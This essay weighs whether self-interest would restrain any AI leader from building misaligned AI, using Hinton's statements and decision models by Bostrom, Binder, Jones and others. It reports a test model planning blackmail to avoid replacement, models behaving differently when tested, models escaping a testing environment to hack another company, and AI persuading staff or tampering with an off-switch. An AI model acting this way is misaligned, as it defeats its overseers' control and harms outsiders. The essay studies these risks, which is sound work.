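# Self-interest as a restraint on building misaligned AI: does it hold whoever leads?

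## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Companies and governments are building AI systems that may come to outdo humans at most mental work. Some of the researchers behind the technology fear that such a system could pursue aims of its own and take power from the people who built it. One reply is that self-interest will make whoever leads in AI take care not to build a machine that could kill them or take away their position. If the reply is sound, a tyrant or a greedy executive would be as careful on this point as a well-meaning leader, and the danger of an AI takeover would not depend on who leads.

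The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the basis of present AI systems. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he told Zhao (2025) that "none of the governments wants" AI to take over. The United States and China compete over nearly everything else in AI, but he thinks they both want to prevent this. Applied to Beijing, the argument is that the Chinese Communist Party, which has held sole power since 1949, does not want to lose it to an AI.

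### How Hinton has put it since 2023

Hinton began to make the argument in the week he announced his departure from Google. In an interview that CNN aired on 3 May 2023, he said that "we all lose" in a nuclear war and that the same goes for AI taking over, as BigDATAwire's *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says* (2023) reported. At the EmTech Digital conference that week, he told the audience that "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," and so "we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it." Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, also reported him saying that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made the development of the technology inevitable. In Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, Hinton's "one hope" is that the two countries will see that they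 are in the same boat. He cited American and Soviet arms control as the precedent.

By July 2025 the Cold War had become Hinton's standard comparison. He made the argument most fully in a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He said that the Soviet Union and America worked together to prevent a nuclear war even at the height of the Cold War, and that all countries could do the same to prevent an AI takeover. His host, Sir Richard Dearlove, took this as a case for a worldwide disarmament treaty. Hinton disagreed, replying that nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, while AI will do so much for medicine and education that nobody will stop building it. He added that one state couldn't check on another's work without access to all its servers.

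Two days later, Hinton made the argument at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to RT's *'Godfather of AI' warns governments to collaborate before it's too late*, a Russian state media report, he compared the cooperation he wanted to joint work on "nuclear non-proliferation", which means preventing more countries from getting nuclear weapons. The podcast wording, about preventing a war, fits his reasoning better because both sides would lose a war. He proposed that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He thought countries could do this without giving away their best technology because the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent" of those for making AI smarter, as quoted in Shanghai Municipal Government's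 *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025).

He was still making the same case in December 2025, in the interview with Zhao and on Ian Bremmer's television programme. GZERO Media (2025) summarised the programme as saying that stopping AI from taking over "is in everyone's best interests". Time's *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), an opinion article from the same week, words the claim most confidently, calling this the one area where "we can expect international collaboration".

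Because of this shared interest, Hinton expects governments to pool research on making AI systems that do not want to take over, but he does not expect them to slow down. He told Zhao that neither countries nor companies will collaborate on making AI smarter, since "they all want to have the smartest AI". The claim that self-interest would restrain any leader from building misaligned AI goes well beyond what Hinton concludes.

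### Misaligned AI, loss of control and misuse

A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and would reject. Hinton's usual example is a safety test in which researchers let an AI system see emails showing that an engineer was having an affair, and let it learn that the same engineer was about to switch it off and replace it. Although nobody had given it the aim of staying switched on, the system made a plan to blackmail the engineer.

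Loss of control means that people, including the makers, can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a company decides to shut down a system that is far more persuasive than any human. The system might convince the staff at the switch that hospitals and power grids would fail without it. Or it might already assign the work in the data centres and have interfered with the switch. Hinton gives both as reasons why an emergency off-button, once proposed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, would not work. The blackmail test, by contrast, showed misaligned behaviour without loss of control, since the researchers could end the test whenever they liked.

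Misuse is harm done by an AI system that does what its controller wants. For example, a secret police force could use a system to read every citizen's messages and accurately list the government's critics. Hinton counts this among the dangers in both China and the United States.

Losing control of an AI system would be a disaster for a selfish leader, as for everybody else. But misuse may be the reason the leader wants the system, and a dictator's system is more useful to the dictator the better it obeys. The self-interest claim therefore gives no reason to worry less about misuse. A leader can have wholly selfish reasons for solving the problem of making AI obey, and then use the obedient system for selfish ends.

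### Why the claim matters to the case for a single leader

Some people who worry about AI would like one actor to be far ahead of the rest. An actor with a rival close behind cannot pause without losing its place. A long lead would give it time to work on safety. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in September 2026. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, he wanted the United States and its partners to keep democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible, to give them "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively".

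A leader with room to slow down also needs a reason to do so. A leader two years ahead could use that time for testing or for getting three years ahead. Good character, elections, courts or a free press might make it choose testing, but then the outcome depends on who the leader is. Self-interest would be a motive that requires no virtue. If self-interest is strong enough, any single leader would use the lead to make sure it keeps control of the technology, and the debate about who ought to lead could be about misuse alone. If it is too weak, the leader's identity affects both whether the system would be obedient and what the leader would do with an obedient system.

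The Cold War comparison is of limited help here. Washington and Moscow held back largely because each feared the other's missiles, and a state with no nuclear rival has no retaliation to fear. Misaligned AI would threaten the leader that built it even after the last competitor had dropped out, so it gives a single leader a better reason for restraint than nuclear deterrence would. It is harder to judge how well this motive works while a competitor remains, a question economists and game theorists have modeled.

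### The premises

Set out in full, the argument needs four things to be true of the leader.

1. **Value.** The leader values survival, or staying in power, above anything that haste would bring.
2. **Threat.** Misaligned AI threatens that survival or power.
3. **Belief.** The leader believes that it does.
4. **Means.** The leader can reduce the danger at a bearable cost.

The argument holds only if all of these conditions are met. A leader who fears death but thinks the danger is imaginary will not be careful, and neither will one who sees the danger but has no practical way to reduce it.

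The value premise requires that the leader would give up money, fame or victory over an enemy to lower the risk. Preferring life to death, as nearly everyone does, isn't enough. Hinton himself doubts that several company heads would do this. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather Of AI' Accuses Altman, Musk And Zuckerberg Of Ignoring Risks* relayed a Guardian interview of November 2026 in which he said that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman understand the risks and would "rather have the money". This is a judgement of their character, which he presented as his belief. Selfish people might choose the money if they thought the chance of disaster small, or expected to enjoy the gains for a good while first. Otherwise the choice is slightly puzzling, since they couldn't use the money if they died. Altman had said in September that the world should trust OpenAI to act responsibly because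 it understands the size of its responsibilities.

Hinton argues for the threat premise as follows. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts in the world instead of only answering questions, has to be able to set itself sub-goals, just as a person who wants to get to America must first get to an airport. Some sub-goals serve almost any goal, most obviously staying in existence and gaining more control. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore tend to adopt both, even if its makers gave it a harmless task. If it is also much more intelligent than people, it will be able to take over if it wants to, by persuasion alone if necessary. This threatens the leader too, because the people standing in a system's way are those who can switch it off, and those are first of all its makers. It is uncertain how likely all this is. Hinton told Zhao that nobody really has any idea what will happen, and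 that he thinks people who are very confident of a good or a bad outcome are "crazy".

Belief in the danger varies widely among the leaders whose decisions matter most. In June 2026 Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of the technology. In September Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy". Public statements are poor evidence of what a leader privately thinks, though, since they can overstate or understate concern. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the American government does regard AI as risky but puts competition with China first. Hinton thinks that many people in the big companies play down the risks in public. A leader may also accept a warning but still launch on schedule because the danger isn't in mind when the decision is made. Hinton told Fortune (2025) that technology leaders mostly attend to immediate research results and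 short-term profits, and do not usually think about the long-term consequences.

Leaders must also have the means to act on their fear. Hinton suspects that the techniques for making AI benevolent are more or less independent of those for making it smarter. If he is right, a leader could fund safety research without giving up much speed, and even a mildly worried leader would do so. But he told One Decision, "We don't know how to do that", referring to making an AI system that does not want to wipe people out. While that remains true, the surest way to lower the risk is to wait, and waiting shrinks a leader's lead. He also told Zhao that most company heads, Musk and Zuckerberg excepted, are aware of the risks and would like to reduce them, but are in "a very difficult situation". The difficulty is how much they would have to give up to make AI safer, and fear for their own lives does not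 reduce that.

### The weak conclusion and the strong one

In this debate, the claim that self-interest restrains whoever leads can mean that every leader has some reason to be careful or, more strongly, that every leader will be careful enough and equally careful.

The weak conclusion holds if the leader wants to stay alive and in power, thinks the danger might be real, and can do something about it without giving up much. Almost any ruler or chief executive meets these conditions, and Hinton's hope of shared research requires nothing more.

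The strong conclusion requires every premise to hold fully: survival must outweigh the prize, the leader must see roughly how large the danger is, and the available precautions must work. All of this must also be about equally true of everyone who might lead. The record of 2026 fits the weak conclusion much better. Xi said in July that countries must work together to keep AI "always under human control", yet his government rejected calls to slow development, which, in Wang's account, it viewed as an American attempt at technological dominance. Senator Ted Cruz said of the prospect of killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". The remark was a quip and is weak evidence, but in it Cruz ranks the danger below losing to China without denying it.

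Hinton himself has named an exception. In the Guardian interview, he predicted an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, perhaps within the year, such as a worldwide power cut or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He thought such a shock would bring the world's leaders to their senses, "except Trump", as the remark appears in 444's Hungarian report *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). If he is right, leaders are not yet acting as their own interest requires, and the president of one of the two leading AI powers would not do so even after a catastrophe. That would defeat an argument meant to hold for any leader. RT's report from Shanghai contains a milder form of the same reservation, that cooperation should be fairly easy for "rational" nations but perhaps "difficult" for the United States under its current administration.

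The case for an arbitrary single leader needs the strong conclusion. One leader might hold back a doubtful system for three years, and another for three weeks. Both would be acting on some reason for care, but the danger to everybody else would still depend heavily on which of them was in charge.

### Which failures a selfish leader has reason to fear

Fear for themselves gives leaders a reason to prevent only the failures that would hurt them. The motive applies in full to the clearest case, a system that kills its makers or takes their power. But misaligned AI can also do a great deal of damage without harming the person in charge.

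In 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports Altman's remark that the account of the incident read like science fiction. The models had done something their makers did not want, and the victim was an outsider. OpenAI had to fear embarrassment, lawsuits and new regulation, but nobody there was in danger of death or overthrow. Those are real deterrents, but their strength depends on whom the leader answers to. A company answers to courts and customers, and an elected government to voters. A ruler who controls the courts and the press may have nothing to fear from an accident that harms only foreigners or the poor. Self-interest therefore gives leaders a weaker and more uneven motive to prevent harm to outsiders than to prevent a takeover.

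A leader who ignores such accidents may also miss a warning. Hinton likens the agent incidents of the summer of 2026 to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, seven years before Chernobyl. A fault that first hurts a stranger may later hurt the owner, but a leader who considers only personal danger has little reason to study it while it is still small.

Some misuse, however, does frighten selfish leaders. Hinton told Zhao that the United States and China both want to avoid making it easy to create new viruses with AI, and that they will cooperate on this too. Creating such a virus is clearly misuse, but leaders could catch it like anyone else. He calls the countries' interests "anti-aligned" on cyberattacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons, because each hopes to use these against the other. Self-interest therefore restrains leaders when they would be among the victims,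 which is true of a few kinds of misuse but not of many kinds of misalignment.

### The commercial version

A second form of the argument relies on the desire for money and power rather than the fear of death. Customers will not pay for an assistant that ignores instructions, and generals will not want a weapon that picks its own targets. Anyone who hopes to earn money or gain power from AI must therefore work on making it obey.

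This version has the advantage of not requiring anyone to believe in catastrophe. An executive who thinks talk of a takeover is nonsense still wants a product that works, and will be rewarded for one this quarter. This explains why even the most reckless developer will spend something on making its AI obedient.

Its weakness is that obedience in ordinary use does not prove safety at high capability. Hinton compares today's AI to a pet tiger cub. The cub's good behaviour tells its owner little about how the grown animal will behave, because the cub could not kill anyone even if it tried. Likewise, a system that cannot take over will obey whether or not it would take over if it could, and customers cannot tell the two cases apart. NDTV adds that models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested. If so, a clean record may partly be a response to being observed.

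Markets also improve products by prompting makers to fix faults after customers complain. That works well for an assistant that books the wrong flight, but it cannot work for loss of control, because by definition nobody is left who can fix it. Hinton told Zhao that the heads of technology companies picture themselves as the captain in *Star Trek*, who says "make it so" and leaves the details to a clever subordinate. He calls this "a hopeless view when AI is more intelligent than us".

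Commercial caution also lasts only as long as it is profitable. Hinton says Google had chatbots working "pretty well" before anyone else and kept them from the public. He thinks the company behaved fairly responsibly, but says it held back partly to avoid interfering with its search business. That motive can change as soon as a competitor releases a chatbot. A company that feared its own product would also have reason to welcome a rule that slowed its rivals down as well. Companies do say they want regulation, but Hinton told NDTV that "on the whole, if you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it."

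## How much risk would a purely selfish leader accept?

A leader who cares only about staying alive can still have a reason to launch an AI system that might kill them. If they never launch, they will die of something else within a few decades, and a system that worked as intended might cure ageing and disease first. Their acceptable risk, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still prefer to launch, is therefore above zero. It depends on their age, patience, willingness to gamble and hopes for what success would bring. Having a rival also changes the acceptable risk, but it can be high even without a rival.

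Bostrom, a philosopher who had long warned that AI could cause human extinction, works through the calculation at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only what would be best for people alive today. He was not describing selfish rulers, but a selfish ruler would make much the same calculation for themselves alone.

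### Launching now or never

In the simplest model the only choice is between launching at once and never launching. A launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, and otherwise succeeds. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without the system and m₁ the lower yearly chance after a success. If a yearly chance of death stays constant, remaining life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so 1 in 40 means 40 years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀, while launching is worth (1 − x) · q₁/m₁. Launching is the better choice whenever

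x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If life became longer but no better, a purely selfish person with average life expectancy would accept a risk of failure of up to 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit is this high because that person would lose 40 years if the launch failed and gain about 1,360 if it succeeded.

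The 97% figure is based only on life expectancy. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that any judgement of what is best all things considered would have to include other important factors. When a reader there treated 97% as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that he had not meant it as one. The simple model leaves out how gains and losses are distributed among people, and it assumes that a year in the distant future is worth as much to someone as next year. A selfish leader would not care about the distribution, but placing less value on distant years could change their decision.

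The figure also depends on a medical revolution. If success added only 20 years to the average 40, the limit would drop to 33%.

### Age and impatience

Put more simply, the highest risk a leader would accept is what they would gain from success, divided by that gain plus what they already have. Someone with 40 years left who would gain 20 accepts up to 20/60, the 33% just mentioned. Someone with 8 years left has much less to lose, so for the same gain they accept up to 20/28, or 71%, by the same formula. At a risk of 50%, the second leader would launch and the first would refuse, though they are equally selfish and agree about the danger. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure.

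Impatience lowers the limit on acceptable risk. Time discounting means giving less weight to a benefit or harm the later it comes, and the formula accounts for it by adding the discount rate to both death rates, m₀ and m₁. With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years and equal quality of life, the formula gives a limit of 97% without discounting, about 44% at a discount rate of 3% a year, and 19% at 10%. The limit falls because most of the extra 1,360 years are so far off that an impatient person hardly counts them, while the years that a failed launch would take are much nearer.

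The highest risk a selfish leader would accept falls less as the discount rate rises if success also makes life better. If a year after success is worth two years now, the limit works out to 72% at a discount rate of 3% and 60% at 10%. The improvement begins as soon as the launch succeeds, so even a very impatient leader gives it nearly full weight.

These calculations assume that a failed launch kills immediately, but a later disaster would deter an impatient leader less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes cases in which an AI system takes over, runs the economy well for a time, and only then causes extinction, perhaps after discovering a technology that lets it stop supplying something people need to live. With the 1,400-year life expectancy and a 3% discount rate, about 40% of the value of success lies more than 30 years ahead. With a 10% rate, only 5% does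 (own calculation), so a leader with that rate would count certain death in year 30 as a small loss. Growiec and Prettner argue likewise that, for society as a whole, discounting may let fast growth now outweigh an extinction that is certain to come eventually.

### Risk aversion and wealth

Most people are also risk-averse, meaning they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately, although the gamble leaves their average remaining lifespan unchanged. To allow for this, he uses a standard curve from health economics on which each extra year of life adds slightly less value than the one before. On his middle estimate of the curve's steepness, the highest risk of death a person would accept to double their lifespan falls from 50% to 40%. The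 other limits also fall only a little, from 97% to 93% and, for an impatient person who expects a life twice as good, from 72% to 61% (arithmetic). A 40% chance of immediate death still sounds like more than most people would accept for a doubled lifespan, so the curve may understate their caution.

Risk aversion makes a far larger difference when the reward is money. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI technology that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He starts from the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times average yearly consumption. As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying, and another 10% of consumption matters less to them. They should stop using the technology once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1%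 risk of death then cancels out a 10% gain in consumption.

How long people would use the technology depends on how fast the pleasure of extra consumption wears off, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person already is. People would then use the technology for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a total extinction risk of one in three. At a coefficient of 2, there is a ceiling on how much well-being consumption can provide. People would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. The answer is just as sensitive to the level of danger. If each year of use carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, people with log utility should not use the technology at all.

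In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the start and calculates the highest risk worth taking for three kinds of reward.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth a year | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

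At a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra purchases do. They are also in the same units as the danger, since cancer and an AI catastrophe would both take away a person's remaining years.

Jones calculates for a planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally, but population size drops out of the first model, so a selfish person with average consumption would make the same choice. With a coefficient of 2, an average American would accept up to a 1.7% risk of death for a lasting 10% rise in consumption. Someone who already consumes a hundred times as much would accept only about 0.014% (arithmetic from the model). This is good support for the self-interest claim, because people who run leading AI companies or large states are already rich.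 If they wanted only more of what money buys, they should accept less risk than almost anyone else.

That reassurance depends on leaders being about as risk-averse as most people. With log utility, the same very rich person would accept a 0.94% risk, nearly seventy times as much as with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. On a lecture slide, Jones (2025) added in parentheses after the one-in-three result: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Growiec and Prettner suspect the same of political leaders and the chief executives of AI companies.

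In Growiec and Prettner's model, the dividing line is again a coefficient of 1. Above 1, well-being has a ceiling, and a benevolent planner who cannot reduce the extinction risk to zero may prefer not to develop the technology at all. At 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and the wealth that a well-behaved AI would create can outweigh the risk. Growiec and Prettner think most people have a coefficient above 1. But they expect a small group to make the decision, and judge from its members' "public appearances and life trajectories" that these people have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. If so, humanity would in effect take the risks that its boldest members accept. This judgment is an impression of some well-known people, not a measurement, but it matters to the result. In Jones's table, the acceptable risk for the same 10% growth ranges from 1.9% to 35%, depending only on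 the coefficient of the person deciding.

### Power and glory as the prize

A leader may expect more from success than the public does. Ordinary citizens might get better medicine and higher incomes, while the leader might also get control of the most powerful technology ever built and a place in history for building it. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence among the reasons some individuals might want to hurry, but he leaves how these rewards are divided out of his calculation.

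A leader who expects a private prize would accept more risk than the public would. Suppose again that success lengthens a remaining life of 40 years to 60. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a risk limit of 33% if life is no better afterwards, 67% if it is twice as good and 93% if it is ten times as good. A public that expected only the extra years would accept a risk of up to 33%, while a leader who expected to enjoy each year ten times as much as now would accept up to 93%. If the risk is between those two figures, launching is good for the leader but bad for nearly everyone else.

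It is hard to say who would value the prize so highly. If power resembles money, someone who already rules unchallenged has little to gain from more of it, so a contented ruler would be careful for the same reason as a contented billionaire. The danger would come from people who still have far to rise, such as a founder who is not yet satisfied or a ruler with ambitions far beyond their own country, and from people who never feel they have enough power. We can't tell which kind of person a leader is just from knowing that they are selfish.

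Failure may also be less bad for a leader than these calculations assume. The 97% refers to the chance that AI kills everyone, and Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would do so. He adds that the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be even higher, plausibly 100% on his assumptions. In the example with 20 extra years of unchanged quality, if the leader expected a 50% chance of surviving an AI takeover and living on much as before, the limit would rise from 33% to 50% (arithmetic). The chance of survival would not reassure a leader who cares mainly about power, because the takeover would remove their power anyway.

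### When the leader can wait

A leader without rivals can delay launching the system while researchers make it safer, but they may die before the launch. Bostrom cites an earlier treatment of this trade-off, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* by Binder (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people at most mental work.

Binder's result can be derived in a few lines. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if the leader launches today, and let d be the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m be the background risk, the yearly chance of dying, or of losing power, if the system is not launched. Waiting a year lowers the launch risk by about d · p. But there is a probability m that the leader will not live to see the launch, which would have succeeded with probability 1 − p, so waiting costs about m · (1 − p). The leader should keep waiting as long as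 the gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal when

p = m / (m + d)

and that is the moment to launch. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, a background risk of 0.1% means launching once the danger has fallen to about 1%. With a background risk of 1% the figure is 9%, and with 5% it is 33%. A ruler who sees a one-in-ten chance each year of a fatal coup should launch at 50%. If doctors cured ageing without the help of superintelligence, and the yearly chance of death fell to 1 in 1,400, a leader who was secure in office should hold out for 0.7% (arithmetic).

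This version treats success as so valuable that the pleasures of life before the launch make no difference. Bostrom includes those pleasures and discounting. His formula for the best moment to launch multiplies the now-or-never limit by Binder's ratio, with the discount rate added to the background risk in the ratio. The table below applies this formula to the average person with 40 years left, assuming success is worth 1,400 years and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year (arithmetic from Bostrom's formulas).

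| Discount rate | Now or never, life equally good | Now or never, life twice as good | Able to wait, life equally good | Able to wait, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 19% | 19% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 15% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% | 60% | 11% | 32% |

A patient person would accept a risk of up to 97% if they couldn't wait, but only 19% if they could. This is the largest effect in favour of the self-interest claim in any of these models, and it requires no concern for others.

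The last two columns also show how impatience can delay or hasten a launch. An impatient leader cares less about benefits in the distant future, but also dislikes waiting for a better life. If success brings only a longer life of the same quality, the benefit is all in the distant future, so impatience makes the leader more cautious, and the limit falls from 19% to 11% as the discount rate rises. If life becomes twice as good straight after the launch, the wish to launch sooner outweighs this caution, and the limit rises from 19% to 32%. At this rate of safety progress, the effect of impatience reverses once life after success is about 23% better than life now (arithmetic). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 9.4 years for a patient person when the system starts with a 50% risk. With a 3% discount rate, the wait is 11.3 years if quality of life stays the same and 6.7 years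 if it doubles.

Greed has a limited effect on a leader who can wait, because the prize will still be available next year. Bostrom notes that even an infinitely good life after success would not justify launching immediately regardless of the risk. In the example above, an infinite prize raises the limit on acceptable risk only to 19% for a patient leader and 34% for one with a 3% discount rate. For a leader with a 10% rate, the limit reaches 54%, which is not cautious (arithmetic).

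All these waiting times assume that safety research is making progress. If it reduces the risk by only 1% a year, a patient person facing a 50% chance of death should launch at once, because they would probably die of old age before the odds improved much. With no progress, launching at once is the better choice in the model even when the chance of death is 95%. Self-interest therefore delays a launch very little when alignment is hardest. If Hinton is right that nobody yet knows how to make AI benevolent, a selfish leader has a reason to wait only if they expect someone to find out fairly soon.

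Bostrom thinks progress would speed up once a finished system existed, because researchers could test the system itself instead of weaker predecessors. Eventually the easy improvements would run out. In these models the best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but a more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The best policy is then to launch earlier if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. A selfish leader would therefore have good reason to want accurate test results and to act on them.

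A leader without rivals might even delay launching AI for longer than is good for people now alive. Bostrom describes how someone who dreads immediate dangers far more than distant ones could postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Even without that bias, the launch could keep being postponed if the people in charge were always healthy and fairly young, because each new group would have its own reasons to wait for decades. Competition would probably prevent this, he writes, so it is more of a worry with a single dominant actor.

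### What is best for the leader and what is best for humanity

Any one person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to die out. By Binder's rule, someone who wants only to survive should therefore launch at a higher risk than would be best for humanity's survival. Binder applies this to governments too. A government threatened by nuclear war faces a larger background risk than humanity does, so it has more reason to gamble on a system that might protect it.

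A selfish person can accept much more risk than someone who aims to keep humanity in existence. Suppose a system starts with a 50% risk, and safety work reduces the remaining risk by 5% a year. By Bostrom's formula, an average person with no time discounting should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If the aim is to keep humanity in existence, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is after about 64 years, when the risk is 2% (arithmetic). The longer wait would not help anyone now in middle age. A great many people would also die during it, which is why Bostrom thinks the interests of existing people matter. He points out that 170,000 people die every day.

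Growiec and Prettner suggest that evolution may have made people more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity's extinction, because when one person dies, others live on and have children. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, but a leader might accept the risk as readily as if it threatened only their own life. In Jones's model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel the chance of extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

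Binder warns that spreading safety methods can increase the danger to humanity, because a selfish leader will launch at a higher level of risk than is best for everyone. Suppose a system has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, falling by a tenth each year. A selfish leader with a background risk of 1% will wait nearly three years for it to fall to 9%. If researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8%, the leader will launch at once. Humanity, whose background risk is 0.1%, would have been better off if the leader had used the technique and waited another 21 years, until the risk was down to 1% (arithmetic).

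In this example the leader would have launched anyway, three years later and at a slightly higher risk, so the technique does harm only if something better would have happened in those three years, such as a new law, a more patient successor or an unexpected advance in research. Unlike a single improvement, a lasting increase in the speed of safety work lowers the limit, because it makes waiting more rewarding. If the leader expected the risk to fall by 20% a year instead of 10%, the limit would fall from 9% to about 5% (arithmetic).

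Selfish people have good reason to pay for work that reduces AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the premise that an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the cases it considers, spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. This supports the weak conclusion that any leader has a reason to take some care, but it doesn't show that a selfish leader would launch only when the risk is low. A leader could fund safety research generously for nine years and then launch at a 32% risk, while acting entirely in their own interest.

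### Objections to the calculation

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Bostrom's argument reckless. His first objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that the argument counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the vast number who might live in the future. Bostrom says that he has left future generations for later work and that his models do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thinks researchers are responsible for which half of an argument they choose to publish first.

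Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble on their behalf. Both complaints matter if the calculation is used to decide what the world should do, but they do not weaken it as a prediction of what a selfish leader would do, since such a leader would ignore future generations and would not ask for consent.

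A critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper compared a risky AI launch to killing 97% of humanity, chosen by lot, so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this lottery is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everybody, and nearly everyone would find it monstrous. The critic thought the launch was, if anything, worse, because the lottery's survivors could at least have descendants. Bostrom answered that one may regard actively killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. He added that the lottery would leave people's lives extremely unequal, which some care about in itself.

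A selfish leader who organised the lottery could leave their own name out of the draw, but they cannot exempt themselves when they launch a system that may kill everyone. The self-interest claim depends entirely on this difference, which gives them a reason to reduce the risk. In these models, however, they may stop reducing it at a level that other people would never have accepted.

The objection most relevant to selfish leaders is about what people want. Häggström thinks that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question mad. One could reply that they misunderstand their own interests, and Bostrom allows that people's stated preferences may differ from what would be best for them. Häggström considers that reply paternalistic. Either way,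 leaders act on the preferences they have, and if they share the average person's reaction, self-interest would restrain them far more than the formulas suggest.

Häggström is guessing about average people, though, and he does not expect those in charge to be as reluctant. He believes that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is driven more by glory and ambition than by money, and he bases this largely on the closing paragraph of one of Amodei's essays. He fears that such a leader will read Bostrom's paper as encouragement.

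## Does fear of one's own AI still restrain a leader who has a rival?

A leader without rivals can stay safe by not launching an AI system. If there is a rival, though, the rival may launch one instead. That system could kill everyone just as easily, and if it works, the rival gets the benefits the leader gave up. Self-interest then gives the leader a reason to hurry as well as a reason to be careful. Several researchers have modelled how these reasons balance when every competitor fears a catastrophe, including one caused by its own system. In some of the models, the competitors still run a large risk of catastrophe.

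### A race in which every team fears its own AI

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

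A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At enmity 0 the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team therefore knows that its own AI could ruin it, and winning does not protect any team from a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real state of AI research, since people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

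- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s · e, so the team gains ε · s · e/μ.
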